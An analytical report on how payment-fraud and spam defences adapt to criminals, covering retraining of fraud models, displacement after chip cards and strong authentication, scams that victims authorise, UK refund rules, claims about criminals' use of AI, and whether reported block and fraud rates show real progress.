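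Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ran all these tests on past payments. The fraudsters in the data had been reacting to the company's real defences and could not respond to the new method. The results show how to make better use of scarce labels, but not how long the advantage would last once fraudsters had encountered the improved model.

### Changes in shopping and changes in fraud

In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' 2013 data, the share of alerts that were correct fell substantially in December. The researchers attributed the drop to Christmas shopping, a change in customer behavior that fraudsters did not cause.

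In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), Lucas, Portier and colleagues measured how much payments change from day to day. They used payments that Belgian cardholders made in person over the 92 days from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day, then tested how accurately it classified other payments by day. Accuracy no better than chance meant the two days were alike, and higher accuracy meant they differed more.

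The differences followed the calendar, with days falling into four groups: ordinary working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays such as Labour Day and Ascension Day, and weekdays in the school holidays. Much of the change was therefore cyclical, with one Saturday resembling the next. A model trained only on working days could do badly at the weekend and recover on Monday without retraining.

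Adding the kind of day as an input to the model helped only slightly. A measure that combines the share of fraud caught with the accuracy of the alerts rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average over five test weeks, but fell in two of them.

This is good evidence that ordinary shopping causes a lot of drift, but weak evidence of how fast fraudsters adapt. If two payments in 1,000 were fraudulent, each sample of 20,000 held about 40 frauds. With so few, fraudsters could have changed their methods completely without making one day's payments noticeably easier to tell from another's. The study also covered only three months and left out online payments.

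Microsoft's developers compared ten products sold by a business partner and found that fraudsters concentrated on one product on 1 March and a different one by 15 April. The fraudsters may have switched because the seller had begun to catch them or because the second product had become easier to resell. Either way, a model trained to score purchases of the first product as risky would have been out of date in about six weeks.

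Companies also cause drift in their own data. Tax and colleagues note that when an online shop improves the model that checks people as they log in, a different mix of fraudsters reaches the payment page, and the payment model may need retraining even though neither customers nor criminals have changed their habits. Redesigning a website also causes drift by making honest behaviour look unusual, so a system that flags anything new can overwhelm investigators with false alarms on launch day.

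### How quickly the defences can change

The slowest way to retrain is to build a new model on a large body of past payments. The 1992 patent described a system that would monitor its own detection and false-positive rates and could start a rebuild automatically when they worsened. But FICO's *How can fraud models combat new tricks?* says that issuers' development cycles lasted from several months to several years, and that this gave fraudsters an advantage. FICO was promoting a faster product, so it had a reason to stress the delay.

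That product adds a layer that adjusts itself as new cases come in. The large shared model beneath it provides stable scores based on a long history of data. HNC's patent had already proposed a second network trained only on payments that the first one scored highly, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did something similar with investigators' labels.

The performance figures for these layers come from the vendors, which had little reason to publish tests in which their products did badly. Finextra's *Fico unleashes Falcon Fraud Manager 6.0*, which reproduces a company announcement, reports an improvement of "up to 44 percent" from the adaptive layer and other new features combined. In a separate FICO test, an adaptive layer detected nearly 20 percent more of the accounts with fraud, at ten false alarms for each true one. ACI Worldwide, another supplier, feeds its model new data every 24 hours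 and reports that the model kept its performance for 13 months, while ordinary models began to deteriorate after three.

Microsoft's developers kept the model fixed and updated its inputs every day. Two of these inputs are a product's fraud rates over the past four weeks and the past eight. If a shop sold 4,000 units of a product in eight weeks and 20 of the sales were fraudulent, the eight-week rate is 0.5 per cent. If 16 of those frauds were among the 2,000 sales made in the last four weeks, the four-week rate is 0.8 per cent. The higher recent rate suggests that an attack has begun, and the model can raise its scores for that product without being retrained.

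With false positives held at 0.5 per cent, this increased the fraud caught by about 2 per cent for one business and 12 per cent for another. The developers split the payments at random into training and test sets, so both came from the same weeks, which made the test easier than predicting next month's fraud. The inputs also depend on labels, and many chargebacks for the past four weeks will not have arrived. The method therefore works best where people judge suspicious orders within hours.

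Companies can also retrain the whole model every day, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did in their experiments. They retrained it overnight because investigators produce enough new labels in a day to be useful. This is much faster than retraining every few months, but still too slow for an attack that starts in the morning and ends by evening.

Rules fill that gap, because investigators can confirm that a suspicious order is fraudulent within minutes or hours and write a rule the same day. A rule written in a hurry covers only fraud that somebody has already noticed, and usually only a few features of it. Fraudsters may get around it quickly, and if nobody removes the rule, it can keep blocking honest customers long after the attack ends.

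In card testing, criminals who hold thousands of stolen card numbers try small payments to find out which cards still work. Stripe combined several of these methods to combat it. The card networks don't label card-testing attempts, so Stripe had to devise its own way to label them before it could train a model to detect them. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes how the company then used the labelled payments to retrain rapidly. Stripe also introduced dozens of simple limits on how many requests its system would accept in a short time. By its own count, these limits alone blocked nearly 40 million card-testing payments in a year.

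In May 2025, Stripe announced a much larger model, trained on tens of billions of payments. It uses the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and treats payments somewhat like text. Gautam Kedia, who leads this work at Stripe, told The Stack that it had not been obvious the approach would work. Like language, payments come in sequences and have regular patterns, but they have fewer distinct elements and nothing quite like grammar.

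Stripe says that its earlier models cut card testing by 80 per cent over two years, and that the new one raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64 per cent almost overnight. If that increase is relative, the old rate was at most 61 per cent, because the new rate cannot exceed 100. The figure is Stripe's own and covers one kind of attack, and the improvement's value to merchants also depends on how many good payments the model flags.

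A model of this type can learn what normal payments look like from unlabelled data, which payment companies have plenty of. It may then need fewer labelled examples of each new kind of fraud, but those examples will still take just as long to arrive.

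## Where fraud went when card defences improved

When a defence makes one kind of fraud harder, criminals can look for a way round it or switch to a method or channel with weaker defences. This switch is called displacement. Over the past twenty years, fraud in Britain and Europe has moved from copied cards to stolen card details used online, and then towards payments that victims make themselves. Displacement explains only part of this shift, because online shopping also grew enormously, which would have produced more online fraud even if no criminal had changed methods.

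### Chip cards and the move online

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every transaction. A thief who copies the stripe, for example with a device hidden in a cash machine's card slot, can write the data onto a blank card and buy things with it. A chip generates a new code for each transaction, so a thief can't reuse a recorded code. In many countries customers also type a PIN, which makes a lost or stolen card harder to use.

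British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which the banking trade body UK Finance compiles from its members' data. UK Finance attributes the decline, which began in 2008, to the introduction of chip cards in Britain and their later spread abroad. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not yet upgraded to chip cards.

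Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City points out that many countries that adopted chip cards in the 2000s saw a marked rise in card-not-present fraud immediately afterwards. Fraud rose as a share of card-not-present spending, so growth in online shopping cannot alone explain the increase. The UK Finance figures start too late to show that increase. Card-not-present losses in Britain fell slightly, from £432.3 million in 2016 to £423.5 million in 2025.

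The United States moved to chips later. From October 2015, a shop that could not read chips generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. Chip payments rose from less than 5 per cent of in-person debit-card spending in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022. But the Kansas City Fed calculates that counterfeit fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person debit spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. In Australia and France the rate was about 0.1 basis points. The Kansas City Fed's February 2026 update puts the American rate at 8.0 basis points in 2023.

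Chips did less to reduce fraud in America partly because criminals could still use the stripe. If a chip doesn't work, the terminal may read the stripe instead, so a criminal can make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. The new liability rule also didn't apply to petrol stations until October 2020. These networks did not traditionally require a PIN, which may be why fraud with lost and stolen cards tripled from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023.

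The same American data allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in card-not-present fraud came from displacement and how much from growth in spending. Card-not-present debit spending on these networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. The combined fraud losses of card issuers, merchants and cardholders were about 14 basis points of that spending in 2011 and 19 in 2021, so fraud rose from about $0.5 billion to $3.4 billion. If the rate had stayed at 14 basis points, fraud in 2021 would have been about $2.5 billion. Growth in spending therefore accounts for roughly $2 billion of the $2.9 billion increase, or about 70 per cent.

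Displacement caused by chips can explain at most the other 30 per cent, and probably much less. The fraud rate was already rising before chips arrived, from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, and it rose no faster in the next four years. Hayashi suggests two reasons why America avoided the surge seen elsewhere. Counterfeiting still worked, so thieves had little reason to give it up. American companies also had fairly advanced defences for online payments already, because online shopping was a large business by the time chips arrived.

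A shift in where honest people shop can also raise the overall fraud rate. Card-not-present purchases grew from 33 to 61 per cent of debit spending on these networks between 2011 and 2021. Because these purchases have a higher fraud rate than those in shops, the combined rate would have risen even if neither type of purchase had become riskier. This helps explain why fraud on all American debit cards rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, figures reported in ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a bankers' association summary.

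### Strong authentication and stolen passcodes

Europe's main defence against online card fraud is strong customer authentication, which legally requires payers to prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as knowing a password and having a particular phone. The EBA (2025), the EU's banking regulator, dates the requirement to 2020. For an online payment, the authentication code must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €20 book cannot use it to buy a €900 laptop.

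The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares payments made with and without strong authentication. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In 2024, card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. For payments to merchants whose bank was outside the EEA, the rate without it was three times as high by value. The law may not require authentication for those payments, and their overall fraud rate was 17 times that of domestic payments.

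These differences are large, but authentication may not account for all of them. Merchants outside the EEA differ in other ways, including how easily the police can reach a thief who uses them. The comparison within the EEA also combines purchases in shops with purchases online, where the fraud rate is 13 times as high.

The law allows exemptions, partly so that customers don't have to prove their identity for every small or routine purchase. One exemption lets an online payment go through without strong authentication if a fraud model scores it as low-risk. It covered about 29 per cent of the online card payments made without strong authentication in 2024.

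The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may be targeting exempt payments, because most kinds of exempt online payment have a higher fraud rate than card payments as a whole. But the average for all card payments, 3.3 basis points, includes purchases in shops. Payments exempted by a fraud model had a rate of 8 or 9 basis points, about the same as the 9.1 for all online card payments. The evidence of targeting is slightly stronger for payments that a merchant takes under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, which had a rate between 12 and 15.

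Criminals can also get through the check by tricking the customer into helping. Suppose a thief with a woman's stolen card details tries to add her card to the digital wallet on his own phone. Her bank texts her a one-time passcode to confirm the request. The thief rings her, says he is from the bank's fraud department, and asks her to read out the code, supposedly to cancel a suspicious payment. Once he has it, he can spend her money with his phone. UK Finance reports that criminals use passcodes obtained by deception both to set up digital wallets and to make single purchases online.

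Card-not-present losses in Britain fell from £452.6 million in 2020 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. The number of cases grew much faster, from 2.1 million in 2023 to a record 3.2 million in 2025. The average case was worth £132 in 2025, compared with £300 in 2016, a fall that UK Finance attributes to authentication. Thieves therefore had to commit fraud on more than twice as many cards in 2025 to take roughly the same amount as in 2016. The crime is less rewarding as a result, but far more people have to report a fraud and replace a card.

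It is less certain that stolen passcodes caused the recent rise. UK Finance bases this explanation on intelligence and feedback, and its statistics do not count such cases separately. In the European figures, manipulation of the payer accounts for only about 9 per cent of online card fraud by value. That share probably excludes many passcode frauds, though, because payments that thieves make themselves with stolen codes would fall into a different category.

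European data show a clear shift towards bank transfers. Card fraud rose by 4 per cent in 2024, to €1.3 billion, while fraud by bank transfer rose by 24 per cent, to €2.5 billion. Fraud in which criminals manipulated the payer made up 74 per cent of transfer fraud by value, up from 65 per cent in 2023. It grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, which accounts for the whole increase in transfer fraud, since other kinds fell slightly.

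Authentication can confirm who is making a payment but not whether somebody is deceiving them, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025). Authenticated bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, the reverse of the pattern for cards. This does not mean that authentication makes transfers more dangerous, because banks usually apply it to larger or riskier transfers, and many of the exempt ones are between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, which criminals seldom target.

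### Payments that victims authorise

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the fraudster deceives the victim into sending the money. British losses from it rose 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million, while cases rose 7 per cent, to 248,070.

UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay a real person or organisation, but a criminal redirects the money. For example, a house buyer gets an email that appears to come from his solicitor, giving new account details for the deposit. In the second, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is lying about what it is for.

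| Type of scam | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice or changed account details | £68.8m | £41.3m |
| Criminal poses as the victim's boss | £4.8m | £5.6m |
| Criminal poses as police or bank staff | £90.9m | £55.5m |
| Criminal poses as another organisation | £55.8m | £36.9m |
| **All redirected payments** | **£220.3m** | **£139.3m** |
| Investment | £109.4m | £221.5m |
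| Purchase of goods that never arrive | £51.1m | £118.1m |
| Advance fee for a prize, loan or deposit | £22.2m | £58.4m |
| Romance | £17.8m | £39.2m |
| **All payments to a dishonest payee** | **£200.5m** | **£437.2m** |

Redirected payments fell from 52 to 24 per cent of all APP losses, while all four scams in the second group reached record levels. Fake invoices and messages from someone posing as the boss are the main forms of business email compromise, the fraud that spam defences are least suited to stopping, but British losses from these two scams combined fell by more than a third in five years.

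Some criminals may have switched from redirecting payments to selling fake investments, but displacement cannot account for all of the growth in losses to dishonest payees. Those losses rose by £237 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses fell by £81 million for redirected payments and by £80 million for fraud that the customer did not authorise. Even if criminals had replaced every pound they lost elsewhere, about £76 million of the rise would remain unexplained.

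Part of the 2025 increase also comes from older crimes. UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams can take years to realise they were defrauded.

### Why these payments look normal, and what banks check instead

A card-fraud model can catch a thief whose device, location or choice of shop is unusual for the customer. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the real customer makes the payment, often on their usual phone, and passes every identity check.

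The amount and the payee may still look unusual, but criminals can make both seem ordinary. The average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments of about £640 each. After the first payment, the payee is no longer new to the account. A profile that averages recent payments, as Falcon's does for cards, would also start to count the transfers as the customer's normal spending. Investment scams often start with small payments too.

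Fraud is also rarer among bank transfers than card payments. In the EEA, about one transfer in 50,000 is fraudulent, compared with one card payment in 6,500. The card model in the earlier example was 140 times as likely to flag a fraudulent payment as a legitimate one, and about one in eight of its alerts was correct. If it worked equally well on European transfers, the odds of an alert being correct would be 140 to 50,000, or about one in 360. The model would probably do worse, because deception removes many of the usual clues.

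Banks therefore look for evidence beyond the customer's payment history. In Britain, Confirmation of Payee compares the name that the customer types with the name on the receiving account. Euro-area banks had to introduce a similar check by October 2025. Checking the name can protect a house buyer who is tricked into paying a criminal instead of his solicitor, because the criminal's account is unlikely to be in the solicitor's name. It does little for somebody who meets "James Brown" on a dating site and pays an account that is in that name. A victim who trusts the payee is also likely to ignore warnings.

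The way a customer uses the banking app can also be evidence of a scam. Somebody following a criminal's instructions may pause in unusual places or move between screens differently, even though the password is correct. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection tools, promote this method in a foreword to the UK Finance report, but give no figures for how many scams it catches or how many customers it wrongly flags.

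Mobile networks also send banks real-time data, through a scheme called Scams Signal, that can help identify a scam in progress. A long phone call during a large transfer, for instance, would fit a scam in which the caller poses as a bank employee. The data would be less useful against an investment scam that reached the victim through social media.

The receiving bank may have better evidence of fraud than the victim's bank. Criminals often collect the money through a mule account, which belongs to somebody who passes on stolen funds. A single transfer of £640 looks unremarkable to the sending bank, but the receiving bank may see a month-old account take in similar sums from a dozen strangers and empty within minutes. British banks share reports of fraudulent payments through a common system so the receiving bank can try to freeze the money.

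Bank branch staff sometimes notice fraud that software cannot. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. According to UK Finance, the scheme that trains branch staff to do this prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

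These methods may explain why redirected payments have declined. UK Finance thinks publicity and payment warnings probably reduced scams involving fake police or bank staff, but it does not measure the effect of each defence. Losses from those scams fell from a peak of £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance publishes the value of the unauthorised fraud that banks stop, but not the value of the APP fraud they stop, so readers cannot calculate from its data what share of APP fraud banks catch.

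### Criminals' use of AI

In June 2026, UK Finance said AI had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. It said AI helps them write more convincing messages, send more of them, and imitate celebrities or a victim's friends and relatives. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin add that criminals use fake video to get past identity checks when opening accounts.

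All of this is plausible, and some of it certainly happens, but the annual figures have no category for AI, so they cannot show how much money it helps criminals steal. BioCatch reports that scam attempts rose by 62 per cent in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, and that phishing attempts rose by 140 per cent. These figures do not separate the attempts that involved AI from those that did not.

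Losses from criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18 per cent in 2025, and cases fell by 23 per cent. Losses from messages faked to look like they came from a boss fell by 53 per cent. These scams depend most directly on impersonation, so they should be growing if AI impersonation were already driving losses. AI may still have made them more convincing while warnings and payee checks improved faster. It may also have contributed to the growth in investment and romance scams, which can use a celebrity's face or months of friendly messages.

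In Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), payment companies described fraud as becoming more sophisticated rather than changing fundamentally, a less dramatic picture than the headlines give. This evidence is also anecdotal. To measure AI's role properly, banks would have to record whether it was involved in each case, and many victims would have no way of knowing.

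### Who pays for the fraud

A bank has a stronger financial reason to stop a scam if it has to cover the loss. In the EEA in 2024, customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from fraudulent bank transfers, compared with 38 per cent for cards. One possible reason is that some banks treat any payment that passed strong authentication as authorised by the customer, even if a criminal had deceived the customer.

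Britain used to rely on a voluntary refund code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that signatory banks refunded 68 per cent of their customers' APP losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17 per cent. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds.

Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but they can do neither if the victim's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. In the third quarter of 2025, firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

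Suppose a criminal persuades somebody to send £10,000 from one bank to a mule account at another. The receiving bank could have prevented this by spending £2,000 on better checks of new accounts. Under the old system, those checks would have left it £2,000 worse off. Now they save it £5,000, for a net gain of £3,000.

At the average refund rates for 2023, a sending bank outside the code would have paid £1,700 for this scam and now pays £5,000. A bank that had signed the code would have paid £6,800, so its bill may have fallen. The new rules therefore gave the strongest incentive to receiving banks and to sending banks that had rarely refunded victims.

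Frontier Economics found that firms had strengthened their checks on outgoing and incoming payments since 2023. In interviews and a survey, firms named the refund rules as an important reason, along with a wish to protect customers and keep their trust.

Fraud also appears to have fallen. In the first year of the rules, the value of APP scams sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was about 21 per cent (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. The largest falls were at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, as one would expect if the rules were responsible. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

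This fall differs from the 19 per cent rise that UK Finance reported for 2025 mainly because Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened, while UK Finance counts them by the date a bank closes the case. Many of the investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably began before the new rules. Without investment scams, its total was almost the same in 2025 (£355 million) as in 2023 (£352 million). That total also includes international payments, which Frontier Economics left out. Frontier Economics could not yet judge what had happened to slow scams, because many victims had not reported them by the time it collected its data in December 2025.

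The rules cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in extra prevention and administration, less than the £73 million reduction in fraud. But the rules exclude payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, and people interviewed for the evaluation said criminals were moving towards methods the rules do not cover. According to UK Finance, APP losses through international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that if the rules had caused most of the increase in international scams, they would have added £39 million a year to losses, enough to cancel most or all of the net benefit.

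The refund rules also give no direct financial incentive to the companies through which criminals find their victims. In 2025, 66 per cent of APP cases began online and 17 per cent by phone or text. UK Finance, which represents the firms that pay the refunds, wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute. Those companies may be able to stop a scam before the victim reaches the bank. In one trial, UK Finance shared information about scams with a large online platform, which then detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts.

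## Whether the defences have held, and what they cost

As a share of spending, card fraud has fallen in Britain since 2016 and fell slightly worldwide in 2024, but it has probably risen in the United States since about 2012. Email providers seem to have bulk spam under control, although most of the recent evidence comes from companies that run or sell filters. The cost of defence is harder to add up, partly because some of it falls on honest shoppers and on people whose mail goes missing.

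### How much spam gets through

Spam grew from about a tenth of all email in 1998 to as much as four-fifths by 2007. In 2017 Google said that spam made up 50 to 70 per cent of the messages Gmail received, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. The security company Kaspersky (2026) puts spam at 45 per cent of email worldwide in 2025.

A fall in spam's share of email from 80 to 45 per cent means a drop from four spam messages for every legitimate one to about 0.8. If filters miss the same fraction of spam in both years, an inbox with 100 legitimate messages now holds about a fifth as much spam as before. But these figures come from different companies, and a company that counts mail after blocklists have removed some spam will report a lower share. The share also depends on how much legitimate mail people send. The most dangerous mail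 can also increase independently of spam's share. Kaspersky counted more than 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15 per cent more than in 2024.

The amount of spam that filters miss matters more to users. Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Google was already using that figure in 2017 and repeated it for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), without explaining the calculation. Google also says it blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If that is 99.9 per cent of the total, about 10,000 a minute still get through, or roughly 14 million a day.

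A block rate can rise without any benefit to users. Suppose spammers send 1,000 messages to a provider's customers and 10 reach the inbox, so the block rate is 99 per cent. If a botnet then sends another 9,000 crude messages and a blocklist stops them all, the block rate rises to 99.9 per cent, but customers still receive the same 10 messages.

The provider also has to find out which spam it missed, and it relies heavily on user reports to do so. If users report only one of those 10 messages, and the provider counts only reported spam as missed, it will calculate a block rate of 99.99 per cent.

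Google's claim in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that its 2024 language model blocked 20 per cent more spam shows how little the headline rate reveals. If Gmail was already blocking 99.9 per cent of spam, only 0.1 per cent was left to block, so the two figures must count different things. The 20 per cent might, for example, cover only spam that had passed the earlier checks. The 35 per cent drop in reported scams would also barely show in the headline rate. Even if the true number fell by as much, the share getting through might only have gone from 0.09 to 0.06 per cent, and "more than 99.9 per cent" would have been true both times.

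Block rates also leave out lost legitimate mail and count a fake invoice that costs a company $50,000 the same as an advertisement for pills. Independent tests avoid some of these problems, but the good ones are old. The TREC tests found that spam did not become harder to recognise in the mid-2000s, and the researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet in 2008 found that Gmail kept more than 99.99 per cent of one campaign out of their test inboxes. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 paper by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, said that filtering had made spam much less prominent in most people's minds.

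Defences against bulk spam have therefore probably met the test of parity. The evidence that they have met it for targeted phishing is much weaker, because a few messages can do most of the damage and hardly affect a rate calculated from billions.

### Card fraud as a share of spending

Card fraud is easier to measure, because a theft leaves a payment on record and the cardholder usually complains. But the main long-run figures cover different cards and different losses. FICO's *Infographic* gives losses on American credit cards. Nilson Report, a trade publication, surveys card companies worldwide for *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). UK Finance covers cards issued in Britain, and *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* (Evans and McGregor, 2026) covers those issued in Australia. The table also includes the Federal Reserve's figures for American debit cards.

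| Cards covered | Earlier rate, in basis points | Later rate, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| American credit cards | 18 (1992) | 5.2 (2012) |
| American debit cards | 7.8 (2011) | 17.6 (2023) |
| All cards worldwide | 6.58 (2023) | 6.43 (2024) |
| British cards | 8.4 (2016) | 5.7 (2025) |
| Australian cards | 7.76 (2023–24) | 7.18 (2024–25) |

According to FICO, the American card fraud rate fell by 71 per cent in the first twenty years after Falcon came out. It seems to have risen since. According to the Nilson Report, the United States accounted for 26.31 per cent of the $51.92 trillion put through cards worldwide in 2024, but 41.87 per cent of the $33.41 billion lost to fraud. That is about $14.0 billion of fraud on $13.7 trillion, or 10.2 basis points, compared with 5.1 for the rest of the world.

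The American rate in 2024 was therefore about twice FICO's figure for 2012. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because FICO's figure covers only credit cards and Nilson's includes losses to merchants and payment processors. But the Federal Reserve's figures for debit cards also more than doubled over a similar period, and only partly because people shopped more online, so defenders have not kept pace with fraud on American debit cards since 2011.

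Worldwide dollar losses to card fraud fell by 1.2 per cent in 2024, while card volume rose by 1.0 per cent. This is a small improvement over one year and could easily reverse. Nilson sells subscribers a series going back to 2010, and its public statements suggest that the loss rate rose before it fell. Its publisher, David Robertson, said that criminals "are no longer outpacing the good guys", which implies that they once were. The public statements do not give the date or height of the peak.

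Nilson expects the rate to keep falling, to 5.7 basis points in 2034, with losses of $48.5 billion on $84.8 trillion of card volume. That rate would be 11 per cent lower than in 2024, but the amount stolen would be 45 per cent higher. Another Nilson article, *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026), identifies a new source of uncertainty, as cardholders have started using AI agents to shop for them. If many people do this, honest payments will look different from those used to train fraud models.

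The British figures cover a longer period and show a clearer improvement. The amount stolen fell by only 4 per cent between 2016 and 2025, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million, but the published rates imply that card spending grew by about 42 per cent, from £736 billion to £1,044 billion. At the 2016 rate, criminals would have stolen about £877 million in 2025, about £280 million more than they did.

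The published rates for the years in between are less reliable. Dividing each year's losses by its rate should give that year's card spending, but the result is £681 billion for 2017, £959 billion for 2018 and £739 billion for 2019. British card spending cannot have jumped by 41 per cent and then dropped by 23 per cent, so some of the rates are probably wrong or in the wrong year. The recent rates look sound. The Payment Systems Regulator's figure of £985 billion for card payments in 2023 gives a rate of 5.6 basis points, close to the 5.8 that UK Finance published.

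The trend in losses also depends on the starting year. Anderson and colleagues reproduced industry figures that put British fraud losses on cards, cheques and online banking at £704 million in 2008 and £441 million in 2010. Losses in the same categories were about £695 million in 2025. They have therefore hardly changed since 2008, despite inflation and a huge increase in online shopping, but have risen by 58 per cent since 2010.

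Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the drop after 2008 came from banks passing losses on to merchants and cardholders. If a thief watches a man type his PIN, steals his card and withdraws £300, the bank may decide the man was careless and refuse to refund him. He then bears the loss, and the bank's fraud figures may never include it. A reported fraud rate can therefore fall because banks have become stricter about refunds.

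### More thefts of smaller amounts

British card fraud losses in 2025 were 11 per cent below their 2018 peak, but the number of cases was 44 per cent higher, at a record 3.78 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance counts each defrauded card as a case, so someone who loses money on two cards counts twice.

Cases have also grown faster than spending. Based on the spending implied by the published rates, cases per £1 billion spent rose from about 2,470 in 2016 to 2,830 in 2023 and 3,620 in 2025. Most of this 46 per cent rise came in the last two years. Britain's defences have therefore kept pace with fraud as measured by money stolen, but not by the number of cards hit. The banks would probably look better if cases were compared with the number of payments, because people now use cards for many small purchases that they once made in cash.

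The amount stolen matters most to whoever bears the loss, which for card fraud is usually a bank or a merchant. A cardholder who gets a refund has much the same trouble whether the thief took £400 or £160. Suppose thieves switch from 100 thefts of £400 to 250 thefts of £160. They still take £40,000, but 150 more people have to report a fraud and wait for a new card. If each case costs the bank £20 in administration, its handling costs also rise from £2,000 to £5,000.

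Researchers who call the defences a success have generally judged them by the fraud rate. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 follow-up involving most of the researchers from the 2012 cybercrime study, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of payments. One of those researchers, Clayton, wrote "we're winning!" about the British figures in *Plus Ça Change* (2019).

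Card figures also cover less than half of the £1.28 billion that criminals took through British payment fraud in 2025. The largest part they leave out is authorised push payment fraud. Criminals can use stolen cards to prepare other frauds. In Australia, advertising services were one of three kinds of business that dominated card fraud at overseas merchants, and 94 per cent of the fraud in that category involved recurring payments. Evans and McGregor think criminals are using stolen cards to buy advertisements for scams. A criminal might use a stolen card to buy a $100 advertisement that persuades somebody to invest $20,000 in a fake scheme, and only the $100 would count as card fraud.

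### Fraud that banks say they stopped

UK Finance also publishes the value of card fraud that banks prevented. Dividing this by the total of prevented and successful fraud gives the share of attempted fraud that they stopped:

| Year | Prevented | Lost | Attempted | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £986.0m | £618.1m | £1,604.1m | 61% |
| 2025 | £1,333.3m | £594.9m | £1,928.2m | 69% |

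On these figures, criminals attempted 20 per cent more fraud by value and stole slightly less. But the prevented amounts are less reliable than the losses, which weakens the evidence that detection has improved. When a fraud succeeds, money is missing and the cardholder complains. The only evidence of a prevented fraud is a refused payment and the bank's opinion that it was fraudulent.

The bank also has to decide how much the thief would have taken. Suppose a thief tries to buy a £500 laptop with a stolen card, and the bank refuses the payment at two shops but approves it at a third. If the bank counts every refused attempt, it will report £1,000 prevented and £500 lost, a success rate of 67 per cent, even though the thief got the laptop.

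Some of the payments counted as prevented fraud may also have been genuine. Banks presumably exclude a payment once the customer confirms it was genuine, but a customer who pays with another card instead never confirms anything. These mistakes would inflate the share of fraud prevented in every year, but they would create a false improvement only if they had become more common. For the whole rise from 61 to 69 per cent to be false, genuine payments would have to make up about 29 per cent of the prevented value in 2025 and none in 2016. That seems unlikely, so the improvement is probably real, though perhaps smaller than it appears.

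UK Finance checks members' data for arithmetical errors and unusual values, but these checks cannot establish whether a refused payment was really fraudulent. The amount of fraud prevented also depends heavily on how much criminals attempt, as the cheque figures show. Banks reported stopping £550.8 million of cheque fraud in 2019 and only £12.3 million in 2023. Losses also fell, from £53.6 million to £5.6 million, so criminals had apparently attempted far less. Losses fell even though the share of attempted fraud that banks stopped dropped from 91 to 69 per cent.

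### What the defence costs

Spam costs society far more than it earns for spammers. Anderson and colleagues reported that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. If the other two-thirds earned money at the same rate, botnet owners made about $8 million in total, and defenders spent more than $120 for every dollar the owners made.

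Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. This ratio of about 100 to 1 understates the imbalance, because it counts only American costs but worldwide revenue. They added that the cost would be much higher if firms had not already invested in blocking spam.

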